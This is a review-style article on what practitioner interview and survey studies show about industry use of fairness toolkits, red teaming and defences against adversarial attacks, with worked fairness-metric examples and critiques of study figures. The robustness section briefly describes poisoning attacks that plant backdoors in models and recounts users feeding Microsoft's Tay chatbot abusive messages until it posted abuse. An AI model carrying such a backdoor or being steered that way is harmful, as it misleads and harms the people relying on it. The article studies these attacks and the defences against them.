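# What industry practitioners report about using AI safety and fairness methods, and how far the reports can be trusted

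## How practitioner studies are made and whom they have reached

Since 2019, researchers in computing, management and the social sciences have interviewed and surveyed practitioners, the people who design, build, test and govern AI systems in companies. These studies examine which safety methods practitioners use and why they don't use others. A safety method is any technique, tool or procedure for finding or reducing harm from an AI system. Examples include a formula that compares a model's error rates for men and women, and an exercise in which staff try to get harmful responses from a chatbot before customers do. Companies tend to group such work under the name responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability.

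Researchers ask developers about their daily practice because outsiders cannot learn it from what companies and researchers publish. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, counted more than 20 firms that had issued principles or guidelines for AI by 2019, including Google, Microsoft and IBM. They also cited an earlier review that had found 106 tools and methodologies for responsible AI. Neither number measures how much developers use the principles or tools. Salesforce, for example, declared that it tests its models with diverse data sets, which leaves open what data it uses, how often it tests, and what happens when a model does badly. Similarly, a fairness metric in a free software library shows only that somebody programmed it.

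Schiff and colleagues, like many others, describe a gap between principles and practice. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) dispute that description in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. They interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking, and concluded that practitioners work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, users and institutions, rather than implementing a principle whose meaning is already settled. The two sides disagree about how to explain what practitioners do, but both find out what practitioners do mostly by talking to people.

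### Four levels of use

"We use a fairness toolkit" can describe very different situations. A fairness toolkit is a software library that computes fairness metrics and offers ways to reduce the disparities it measures. Awareness means having heard of a method and knowing roughly what it is for. Trial means having run it once or twice, perhaps at a researcher's request. Regular use means applying it repeatedly in real work, for instance before every release, and adoption begins only at this level. Competent use also requires choosing a method that suits the case, reading the result correctly and acting on it.

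People do not always pass through such levels in order. *Exploring the role of organizational policies and procedures in promoting research utilization*, a study of registered nurses, draws on Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, with its stages of knowledge, persuasion, decision, use and confirmation. Nurses sometimes go straight from hearing of a practice to using it. Similarly, an engineer whose employer adds a fairness check to the release procedure may run the check for years without being convinced of its value.

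Health researchers have measured use on finer scales than yes or no. In *Implementation outcomes of evidence-based quality improvement for depression*, researchers interviewed medical directors and service chiefs about a telemedicine programme in 11 outpatient clinics. The interviews took place roughly a year after the last clinic had enrolled its first patient, when research money no longer paid the clinical staff. The researchers placed each clinic on one of eight ranked levels, three for non-use and five for use. A yes-or-no question would have grouped together the ten clinics that were using the programme, but seven of them had integrated it, one was refining it, and two were using it mechanically. The remaining clinic was not using it.

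Studies of AI practitioners often fail to distinguish between knowing about a method, using it, and using it well. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 people about the adoption of fairness toolkits. Respondents were recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid respondents, with priority given to people already familiar with fairness and its toolkits. They reported how often they used the toolkits by answering a single question, and no question tested whether they used them well. The design suits the study's purpose of learning which attitudes go with more frequent use. It cannot yield an estimate of how many developers use a toolkit, because developers who had never heard of one had little chance of being included.

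The same difficulty affects summaries of the field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 practitioner studies. It defines awareness as recognising that responsible AI concepts exist and matter to the organisation, so a person can count as aware without knowing of any method. In many of the older studies it covers, the researchers introduced participants to a tool they had not seen before, which provides evidence about trial but not about adoption. It also cites a 2023 study in which many practitioners used a toolkit by running every metric it offered, without understanding the metrics.

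### From recruitment to published claim

Most practitioner studies rely on semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a list of topics but may pursue whatever the participant raises. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2019), an early and much-cited example, is based on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies.

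No register of AI developers exists from which to draw a random sample, so researchers start with people they can reach. For their main round of interviews, Holstein and colleagues looked for news stories about biased products and wrote to members of the teams responsible. They also emailed contacts at more than 30 companies and asked everyone to pass the invitation on, a method called snowball sampling. Many contacts declined. Some feared that the press would identify them, some distrusted researchers known for criticising products from outside, and some worried about revealing trade secrets. The researchers promised to remove names from the transcripts, destroy the recordings after transcription, and let interviewees check their quotations before publication.

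Other teams also use purposive sampling, choosing participants for variety. Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted people from policing, commerce, research and survivor support. They found six participants through professional connections, three through their own searches and five through referrals. They state that no participant represents a wider profession or type of organisation.

Holstein and colleagues began with six half-hour conversations with product managers, and left the word "fairness" undefined unless someone asked. They used the themes from those conversations to develop a longer guide for the other 29 interviews, which ran for 40 to 60 minutes and followed the stages of development from data collection to the repair of a finished product. At each stage, the interviewer asked about a specific episode, such as a time when the team had discovered a fairness problem, and how the team had decided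 what to do. Interviewees then imagined going back to that moment with an oracle that could answer any question. This let them name needs for which they knew of no existing solution. For each question they put to the oracle, the interviewer asked how the team currently tried to answer it.

The recordings came to about 25 hours. In another study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) recorded only 11 interviews. They spoke with most of their respondents for 60 to 90 minutes and kept up conversations before and after to build trust on a sensitive subject. Without a recording, an analyst depends on notes, which lose most of the participant's exact words.

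Researchers then label passages of the transcripts with short descriptions, called codes, and group the codes into broader themes. The usual name for the procedure is thematic analysis, although Holstein and colleagues used a close relative, affinity diagramming, in which codes go on a board and the team moves them into clusters. An invented answer shows what happens to a participant's words:

> Legal wanted a fairness check before launch, so I ran the toolkit over a weekend. Older applicants came out worse on two metrics and fine on a third. Nobody could tell me which metric mattered, so we shipped, and I haven't run the toolkit since.

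| Passage | Code |
|---|---|
| "Legal wanted a fairness check before launch" | request from outside the team |
| "worse on two of the metrics and fine on a third" | metrics disagree |
| "Nobody could tell me which one counted" | no guidance on choosing a metric |
| "so we shipped" | launch despite doubt |
| "I haven't run it since" | single use |

If several other transcripts contain codes such as "unsure which definition applies", the analyst might group these with "metrics disagree" and "no guidance on choosing a metric" under the theme "difficulty in selecting metrics". The published claim could then be that practitioners struggled to decide which fairness metric suited their product, which is a fair reading. A hasty reader of the same transcript might instead count the speaker as a user of fairness toolkits, though the last sentence shows that the speaker tried one without success.

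Coding involves judgement, so research teams check one another's work. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse data for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. Both interviewers attended every session, coded the first few transcripts separately and each drafted a codebook. They then compared and merged the drafts, and went back to earlier transcripts when a definition changed. They ended with 47 sub-codes under 21 codes. Agreement between two coders helps check their interpretation of an interview, but it can't establish whether the interviewee's account was accurate. Interviews yield self-reports, meaning people's own accounts of what they or their teams do, which nobody has compared with records.

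Researchers commonly stop recruiting interviewees at saturation, when further interviews bring up little that is new. A sample of 20 or 30 may be enough to reach that point, but it is too small to estimate how common a practice is. If six of 30 interviewees mention a problem, the other 24 may not have it, or it may never have come up, since the interviewer varies the questions. An interview study can still establish that a problem occurs, how it comes about, and how those affected explain it.

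### Surveys, workshops, observation and experiments

To find out how widespread the themes from their interviews were, Holstein and colleagues turned them into answer options for an anonymous online survey. Of the 287 people who began it, they analysed the 267 who finished at least one section beyond the questions about themselves. Researchers often pair interviews with a survey in this way. *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025), which covers research methods in software engineering, notes that a survey reaches many people but usually in less depth than a case study of one project or team. Holstein and colleagues recruited survey respondents much as they had recruited interviewees, through contacts at more than 40 companies and through social media. The survey therefore reached a wider range of people, but they were not a random sample, so its percentages describe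 only those who answered.

Paid panels reach people outside researchers' own networks, but researchers can be less sure who is answering. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) had 149 survey participants for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* and excluded 17 who had not finished and two who had taken under four minutes. Of the remaining 130, 99 came from Prolific. The researchers used the platform's filters and their own questions about AI experience to screen out people from other lines of work, but those answers are also self-reported.

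With a large enough survey, researchers can also test which answers are correlated. Voria and colleagues found that respondents who expected toolkits to perform well were more likely to intend to use them, and that habit was the strongest predictor of how often respondents said they used them. Their model accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in reported use. Because each respondent answered the main questionnaire only once, the direction of influence comes from the theory behind the model rather than from the survey data, and frequent use may well produce the habit.

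In a workshop, several practitioners work on a task together, often using a prototype or a draft checklist. Workshops are good for improving a method because researchers can watch people from different jobs argue about a tool and struggle with its wording, details that few would recall in an interview. But they are poor evidence that anyone has adopted the method, because the organisers choose the tool and set aside the time, which a product team may never do for itself.

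Observation gives the most direct view of practice. In contextual inquiry, a researcher sits with people at their ordinary work and asks about each step as it happens. An ethnographer does something similar over weeks or months. Either may notice shortcuts that people wouldn't think to mention or would rather not mention. But access is hard to get. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because companies conduct red teaming in confidential settings, and partly because watching someone write an attack prompt reveals little about their reasons for writing it. To guard against idealised memories, they read participants' published papers and dataset descriptions beforehand and based the interview questions on them, which is possible only with people who publish.

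Controlled experiments are the best way to establish cause. A researcher might give a documentation template to a randomly chosen half of a group of developers, then compare how many faults each half finds in the same dataset. A clear difference would show that the template helps under those conditions, but not that developers would use it when a deadline is near.

### The 2026 review and its corpus

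The fullest review of this research, by Deng and colleagues, appeared in August 2026. They started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases by keyword. They also searched other databases, such as PubMed and Web of Science, where they looked at the first 300 results for each query. They then followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new. They selected peer-reviewed papers from between 2018 and August 2025 that reported empirical work with human participants, including industry practitioners, and concerned AI specifically. Two of the researchers annotated the papers and grouped their annotations into themes, which the whole team then discussed and amended. They read the papers without using generative AI.

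The review by Deng and colleagues is in effect a thematic analysis of other people's thematic analyses, and it counts papers. Its finding that more than 120 papers mention a lack of organisational support therefore shows how often researchers report the complaint, not what share of practitioners make it.

| Method | Papers | Mean number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
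| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | not given |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some papers combine methods, and 18 used both workshops and interviews. If the workshop and interview counts both include those 18, at least 14 of the 161 papers used none of the five methods, and Deng and colleagues do not say what those papers used. Even so, two-thirds of the papers relied on interviews, and very few used methods that would show behaviour directly or isolate a cause.

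The number of studies published each year has grown quickly. Deng and colleagues found two papers from 2019, 11 from 2020, 21 from 2022, 37 from 2023, 49 from 2024 and 21 from 2025 up to August. They give no figure for 2021, but subtracting the other years from their total leaves 20. More than half of the papers date from 2023 and 2024. Deng and colleagues note that most of the studies concern predictive or traditional machine learning, and that there was still little research on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by their cut-off.

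Deng and colleagues report that interview studies had a mean of 27 participants, a range of 12 to 55 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of 25.79. These figures cannot all be right. With that mean and range, the standard deviation can be at most √((27 − 12) × (55 − 27)), or about 20.5, and it would be that high only if every study had either 12 or 55 participants. The mean of 27 is therefore best taken as a rough guide. The mean for surveys is a poor guide to the typical survey because a few samples of around 1,000 people pull it up, and the standard deviation is 354.

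The share of studies with American participants is also in doubt. Deng and colleagues put it at 130 of 161 papers, about 80 per cent, but later write that 38.42 per cent of studies recruited from the United States and 14.21 per cent from the United Kingdom. Those percentages equal 73 and 27 out of 190, and 73 and 27 are the numbers of papers with American and British authors. The later passage may therefore describe authors by mistake. If so, the 80 per cent figure would stand, but only the underlying database could confirm this.

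About 87 per cent of the papers have an author from a university and roughly 20 per cent have one from industry, with some overlap. Of the review's nine authors, five work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published papers that met the inclusion criteria. Three of them, Kenneth Holstein, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the 2019 interview study on fairness with two others. Wallach also co-wrote Microsoft's technical report on Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit whose uptake the review discusses. Such researchers know the literature and can get access to companies that others cannot, but they are also judging their own work and, in part, their employer's products.

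The review also doesn't always match its sources. Deng and colleagues cite Voria and colleagues for the finding that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where organisations support it. In Voria and colleagues' survey, habit predicted use, but they did not estimate how many developers had formed the habit, and organisational support had no statistically significant effect on either intention or use. It is safer to check the underlying studies before relying on a particular claim in the review, including its claim that adoption has grown.

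The review by Deng and colleagues also leaves out research on how companies defend models against deliberate attack, which is published largely in separate venues. Their published search string contains "fairness", "safety" and "red team" but no term for robustness, security or adversarial attack, and their reference list includes no studies of such defenses.

Deng and colleagues describe a narrow group of participants in the 161 studies. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. About 43 per cent of the papers reported participants' gender and race, and many of those had, by their own account, too many white, Western men. The studies often include machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers who study users, but seldom lawyers, executives or procurement staff. Deng and colleagues also call for research inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most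 capable models.

Studies from 2026 reach some new kinds of participant. The 19 interviewees in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) all evaluate products built on large language models. They work at firms from startups to the Fortune 500, and they include four designers and two marketing professionals. Fourteen are men. Researchers also now use the word "practitioner" more broadly. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues apply it to all 22 people they interviewed about red-teaming data, although 15 were PhD students and one was still at high school. They had tried to recruit more people from companies, but only 16 of their 76 invitations went to practitioners in industry, and three of those accepted.

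## Fairness testing: what practitioners use and where the tools fail them

A fairness toolkit compares a model's results for different groups of people. The developer supplies three columns of data about a set of past cases: the model's prediction, the correct answer, and the group each person belongs to. The software uses these to calculate a figure for each group, such as the share of women the model selected. It then calculates fairness metrics, which are differences or ratios between the groups' figures. Most toolkits also include mitigation algorithms, which are designed to reduce any disparity. These can rebalance the data before training, change what the model optimises during training, or alter the finished model's outputs (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*).

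In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues studied how developers worked with two of the best-known toolkits, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Fairlearn. (Wesley Deng is also the first author of the 2026 review.) AIF360, from IBM, has over 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, also aims to guide users on when to use which metric. IBM advises using AIF360 only for allocation or risk assessment, such as deciding who gets a loan, and only where protected attributes such as sex or race are well defined.

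### Why two sound metrics can disagree

Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist job applicants from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants the model selects | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants the model selects | 40 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (share of qualified applicants selected) | 80% | 80% |
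| False positive rate (share of unqualified applicants selected) | 20% | 5% |
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 80% | 92% |

The equal opportunity metric compares true positive rates. The model passes because qualified applicants in both groups have an 80 per cent chance of selection. Disparate impact is the ratio of the selection rates, where 1 means equal rates. Here it is 20 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 0.4, so the model would fail even a lenient test that required group B's rate to be only half of group A's. It also fails equalised odds, which requires both true positive and false positive rates to match.

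The developer can repair the ratio only by making another measure worse. To select 50 people from group B without changing the true positive rate, the model would have to add 30 unqualified applicants, which would raise group B's false positive rate from 5 to 42.5 per cent. Cutting group A's selections to 20 would also equalise the selection rates, but it would reject at least 30 of group A's 50 qualified applicants, so the group's true positive rate could be no higher than 40 per cent.

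When groups differ in their share of qualified people, no model that is better than chance can satisfy both equalised odds and equal selection rates. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* is the true positive rate and *f* is the false positive rate, the group's selection rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Equalised odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups, so the groups' selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *p*, which in this example is 0.3 × (*t* − *f*). The selection rates are equal only if *t* equals *f*, meaning that the model selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones.

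Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues list considerations that previous work has proposed for choosing between metrics, including whether a reliable right answer exists, how the groups' base rates differ, how much harm each kind of error does, and what regulations require. In the shortlisting example, much depends on how the company decided which applicants to label as qualified, and the three columns of data can't show whether those labels are accurate. If they record ability accurately, equal opportunity is a reasonable standard, and the low ratio reflects differences that arose before anyone applied. But if the labels come from past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated group B, then more than 20 of its applicants may be qualified, which would make the reassuring 80 per cent figure wrong.

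The law doesn't specify a fairness metric either. Under European Union law, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A ratio of 0.4 might help show a disadvantage, but whether the company can justify the rule is a legal judgement. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to an open-ended standard than to a rule.

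Researchers have not agreed on a default either. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 26 studies that use average odds difference or related metrics, 25 that use statistical parity difference, 24 that use equal opportunity difference and 13 that use disparate impact. Average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and statistical parity difference is the gap in selection rates. For the shortlisting model, the three most common metrics would give gaps of 7.5, 30 and 0 percentage points. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found 21 different metrics in 22 hiring studies.

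### How many teams measure fairness

In the 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, 23 per cent of those asked said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their team had fairness metrics or performance indicators, and 20 per cent said the same of automated fairness tests. These percentages represent roughly 16 and 14 people, because the survey showed respondents only the follow-up questions that applied to them, and about 69 of the 267 respondents (26 per cent) saw these two. Most teams in the interviews also had no fairness metric to track.

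In a more recent study, *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people whose projects spanned 23 countries. They recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and left fairness out of the invitations so as not to attract only people who already cared about it. When asked how their teams checked fairness, three participants reported using explicit fairness metrics, 12 reported little or no evaluation, and 11 reported relying on ordinary performance metrics, such as accuracy or the F1-score, which combines two measures of how well a model finds the cases it is looking for.

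These counts are uncertain because a summary table in the same paper gives 2, 8 and 16 instead of 3, 12 and 11, and the paper lists two participants under two categories each. But in both versions, very few participants used explicit metrics.

Some of the non-use may also be harmless, because a team whose model makes no decisions about people has little reason to compare men with women. Participants worked on wireless communication, remote sensing and optical detection as well as banking and health care. One of the few credited with explicit metrics builds smart-city applications, and one of this participant's fairness requirements was that a model should predict traffic consistently across all types of road. Most participants belonged to teams of four to 12 people, and some worked in universities or research labs, so the study provides little evidence about large companies with dedicated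 responsible AI staff.

de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, found similar habits at one South American software company with 1,200 employees. In June and July 2024 they held 22 interviews of 15 to 25 minutes with people on four projects, including facial recognition and the translation of sign language. They also compared what people said with test plans and internal documents that participants supplied. Teams mostly improvised. They tried varied inputs, adjusted the model and tried again, and several people named accuracy, precision or recall as their way of checking for bias. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from the company's professional testers. The two 2025 studies share an author, Ronnie de Souza Santos, so they are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

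The shortlisting example shows what can go wrong when accuracy is used to measure fairness. The model makes 172 correct decisions out of 200, an accuracy of 86 per cent. One researcher told Boufaied and colleagues that a model trained on Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80 per cent, and the shortlisting model meets that standard. Calculating accuracy for each group does not help much, because it is higher for group B, at 92 per cent against 80. Most of group B is unqualified, so rejections are usually correct. A model that rejected everyone in group B would still be 80 per cent accurate for that group.

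Recall is different because it is another name for the true positive rate. A developer who compares recall across groups is testing for equal opportunity, even if they don't call it a fairness metric. A single recall figure for the whole population can't show differences between groups. One data scientist in Boufaied and colleagues' study described looking for differences in accuracy by gender and age, but neither 2025 study reports systematically who split their performance figures by group. Some of the 11 participants in the proxy category may therefore have been measuring a form of fairness without calling it that.

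### Tools built for another stage or another task

Practitioners often don't use fairness tools because of problems with the tools themselves. When Holstein and colleagues did their interviews, fairness research mostly treated the training data as given and tried to correct the model, but many interviewees said their teams turned first to the data. In the survey, 65 per cent of respondents said their teams had some control over data collection, and 58 per cent of these considered fairness at that stage. Only 21 per cent of respondents were on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of those, 73 per cent had collected more training data, the most common remedy.

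An engineer working on automated essay scoring explained that, to score African American students fairly, the model needed high-scoring essays by them, which were rare in the data. Finding more would normally mean paying people to score a great many essays, and the engineer wanted to know which schools to sample before spending the money. A toolkit can show that a group is doing badly, and some mitigation algorithms can give its existing essays more weight, but neither shows the team where to find new ones.

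Changing the data was still the usual approach in the 2025 studies. Seven of Boufaied and colleagues' participants reported techniques such as resampling or balancing the data, two reported techniques applied to the model, and 11 reported no technique. De Souza Santos and colleagues report that one team at the South American company varied the shirts, positions and hands in its images, while others generated artificial examples of people missing from the original data. Such changes may well help, but a team cannot know by how much unless it compares groups afterwards.

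Toolkits also suit some tasks better than others. The metrics in the shortlisting example deal with allocation, where a model hands out something limited. Holstein and colleagues interviewed people working on web search, chatbots and image captioning, where the harm often lies in what the output implies about a group. One captioning system tended to label female doctors as nurses. A carefully designed test set helped the team trace the fault to imbalances in its training data, and the team removed the fault by replacing both labels with "healthcare professional". A search team had a related problem with pictures of chief executives, most of which showed white men. When it tried changing the results, many users objected to what they saw as manipulation. The correct selection rate is hard to determine in that case because users disagreed with the team about what the results were supposed to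 represent.

Even within prediction, toolkits support classification, which sorts cases into categories, better than regression, which predicts a number. In the 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, 11 participants had to predict which students needed tutoring, and seven started with regression. Five of the seven switched to classification when they saw that both toolkits supported it better. This switch can change who gets help, because a school can use predicted grades to tutor the weakest students first, while a pass-or-fail prediction treats a student just below the pass mark the same as one far below it. Only two participants raised concerns about letting the tool shape the problem.

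Language models make the mismatch worse, because a chatbot's answer is neither a selection nor a rejection. One of Boufaied and colleagues' participants improvised a test by asking a chatbot the same question as a Christian and as a Muslim user, and counted the chatbot as fair if the results were equal. This check is sensible, but someone still has to decide when two pieces of text are equal. Deng and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that toolkits and other aids still fit particular products, industries and ways of working poorly, even as more companies adopt them.

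### When the group labels are missing

A toolkit can compare groups only if someone has recorded which group each person belongs to, and many companies do not have that information. For instance, privacy law and the policies of schools and districts typically prevent companies that sell software to American schools from collecting pupils' individual demographic details. Holstein and colleagues asked 69 per cent of their respondents about tools for checking fairness without individual demographics, and 70 per cent of those asked said such tools would be very or extremely useful.

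A few teams tried to make do with demographic figures for whole regions or organisations, but soon gave up for lack of time and staff. Such figures can also mislead. One interviewee pointed out that a company may know a school's make-up without knowing that only its gifted or remedial pupils use the product.

Another option is to guess each person's group. A team working on automated hiring built a model that estimated applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided against using it because it was unreliable. In the shortlisting example, suppose such a model puts 20 people from each group in the wrong group at random. The 100 people labelled A then include 20 from group B, and their expected selection rate falls from 50 to 44 per cent. The rate for those labelled B rises from 20 to 26 per cent. The measured ratio is then about 0.59 instead of the true 0.4.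 Random errors make a disparity look smaller, while non-random ones could make it look smaller or larger.

Researchers have proposed encryption that would let a company use demographic details only for fairness checks. Interviewees thought such encryption was necessary but not enough, because they would still have to convince schools, customers and policymakers that the data was safe and worth the risk.

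In other cases the labels exist, but the data contains too few people from a group. When Boufaied and colleagues asked about applying fairness, 12 of 26 participants mentioned data problems, the most common difficulty. An engineer in Ecuador described a system that often failed to recognise people with dark skin, because its American dataset did not match the local Black population. Her company set up its own team to create and label data. A toolkit could have measured that failure only if the test data had included enough Black Ecuadorians.

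### Groups that nobody thought to test

Before comparing groups, a team has to choose them. Holstein and colleagues found that testing often failed at this step. A technical director said people tend to begin with ethnicity and gender, although for software that grades writing the most important division may be between native and non-native speakers. Of the 80 per cent of respondents who were asked, 62 per cent said help in identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful.

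Teams therefore often learned about bias from their customers. A software engineer working on image classification said that you release the model and find out "if someone raises hell online". Fifty-one per cent of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team found serious problems only after release, despite having run user studies. A researcher who tested chatbots could recruit only eight or ten people at a time, too few to represent many kinds of user. Interviewees said that in security, by contrast, their teams looked for weaknesses before anyone complained.

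Complaints are a poor substitute for testing because they come only from people who notice a fault and report it. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom learns how the model treated anyone else. A complaint also doesn't show how widespread the fault is. A manager of a translation product said that a hundred examples of the same error would make it much easier to persuade colleagues to fix it. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80 per cent suspected they might have missed some.

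Teams cannot always fix a fault they know about. Customers told one image-captioning team that its system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major stars from others. The obvious fix was to add more pictures, but a developer said nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese celebrities looked like. Better software could help such a team search for weak spots, but the team would still need people who know the country.

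### Mistakes people make with a working toolkit

In a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues gave practitioners both data and fairness software and watched them work. Of the 41 practitioners who answered the invitation, 11 completed the study. All 11 had met fairness problems in their jobs, but none had used a fairness toolkit. They received records of about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to predict who needed tutoring. Then, in an hour-long session, they explored two toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, for about half an hour, chose one, and tried to use it while thinking aloud.

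Nine participants took sex to be a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex or address. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. It often fails because other columns contain much of the same information. If the company in the shortlisting example deleted the group column, the model might still separate A from B by postcode or school. None of the seven considered this possibility. Deleting the column from the test data as well would also leave the toolkit with no groups to compare.

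Most participants copied their code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to think through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute might imply. The short session may have encouraged shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work, where time is also short. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The sessions are good evidence of what goes wrong when people first use a toolkit, but they cannot show whether the same people would improve after a month of regular use.

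People are unlikely to report this kind of failure, because they may not know they are making a mistake. When Boufaied and colleagues asked what made fairness hard to validate, ten of the 26 participants blamed the data and only two mentioned unclear definitions. Yet the researchers noted that most participants began by confusing fairness with accuracy or robustness, and one said he had never heard of fairness in this sense. The answers improved after the interviewers explained the idea to those who needed it. Counts of reported obstacles therefore probably understate gaps in knowledge and give too much weight to problems that are easy to see, such as missing data.

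The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A better product could support regression, deal with incomplete group labels, or help a team plan its data collection. Gaps in knowledge call for teaching, some of which the toolkit can provide. Of the 39 people who told Deng and colleagues why they would explore a toolkit, 32 said they would do so to learn about fairness concepts. The researchers suggest worked examples for particular industries and warnings about common mistakes. Citing work by Madaio and colleagues, they add that a well-designed checklist may stop people from forcing a problem to fit a toolkit. They did not test these suggestions.

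Practitioner studies have been slower to offer guidance on choosing a metric. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) points out that neither Holstein and colleagues nor a later interview study with 18 practitioners connected what practitioners said to suitable metrics. It credits Smith and colleagues with a framework that helps practitioners find the right category of metric. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe a similar aid called the Fairness Compass, a decision tree that leads from ethical principles to a definition of fairness. They add that people who know the setting should be free to refine such a guide.

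Practitioners seem to accept that they need such people. Deng and colleagues asked respondents whom they would consult about a fairness issue. Of the 27 who answered, 21 chose legal and regulatory experts and 20 chose experts in the business area. For the shortlisting model, a recruiter who knows how managers decided which applicants were "qualified" could help more than any of AIF360's metrics in deciding whether to trust equal opportunity.

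## Robustness: why companies rarely defended their models against attack

In a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, practitioners described security as a field where teams look for weaknesses before anyone complains. Other studies suggest that teams did this for networks and passwords but seldom for machine learning models. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on these models and defences against them.

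### Attacks, defences and what they cost

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as when a spammer disguises a message to get it past a filter. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. This can make the model worse overall or plant a backdoor, a pattern that later triggers an output the attacker chose. In model theft, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses its outputs to build a copy. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

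Adversarial training is a common defence against evasion. The developer repeatedly searches for small changes to the training examples that would fool the current model, then trains the model to answer the changed examples correctly. The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. If it takes ten steps per example, and each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, the total is about eleven times as much. The developer must choose which kinds of change to guard against, and the model may remain vulnerable to others. According to *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of attacks and their occurrence in the real world, current defences are costly and make models less accurate.

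Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) explain in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* that many defences have failed once attackers took them into account. Researchers therefore turned to certified defences, which mathematically guarantee, for instance, that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer. These often reduce accuracy too, and may require a larger and more complicated model.

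### Early evidence on awareness

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, asked 28 organisations how they protected their models (*Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2020). They interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, though sometimes one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees and ten worked in cybersecurity, so they should have been better prepared than most. Yet of the 25 that gave a usable answer, only three said they secured their machine learning systems, and 22 said they lacked the right tools. The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 out of 28, which would be correct only if the three organisations that gave no usable answer also lacked them.

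Only five of the 28 organisations reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attack. Others knew of the threat but had more urgent worries. One analyst, whose main concerns were targeted phishing emails and malware, said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

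Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would affect each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft, and only two chose evasion, which academics had studied most. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) The researchers suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse after Twitter users fed it abusive messages.

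*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of individual practitioners that ran between July and October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened the online questionnaire, 94 completed it, and the researchers removed 11 students, leaving 83. Although the questionnaire explained four attacks, 24 per cent of participants had heard of none of them. Up to half had implemented general measures such as access control, but few had implemented adversarial training. For each attack, 10 to 20 per cent gave the most advanced answer available, but the paper is inconsistent about what that answer meant. The questionnaire asked about putting a defence in place, while the discussion of the results refers to carrying out the attack.

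Sixty-five per cent of participants called it important or very important to secure their models, but they scored hardly any better than the rest on awareness of attacks and defences (the correlation was 0.07). The introduction stated that the survey was about security and privacy awareness, and Boenisch and colleagues suspect that some people gave the answer they thought desirable. This may also have attracted people interested in security, in which case awareness among practitioners in general was even lower.

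### Defences that practitioners did not recognise

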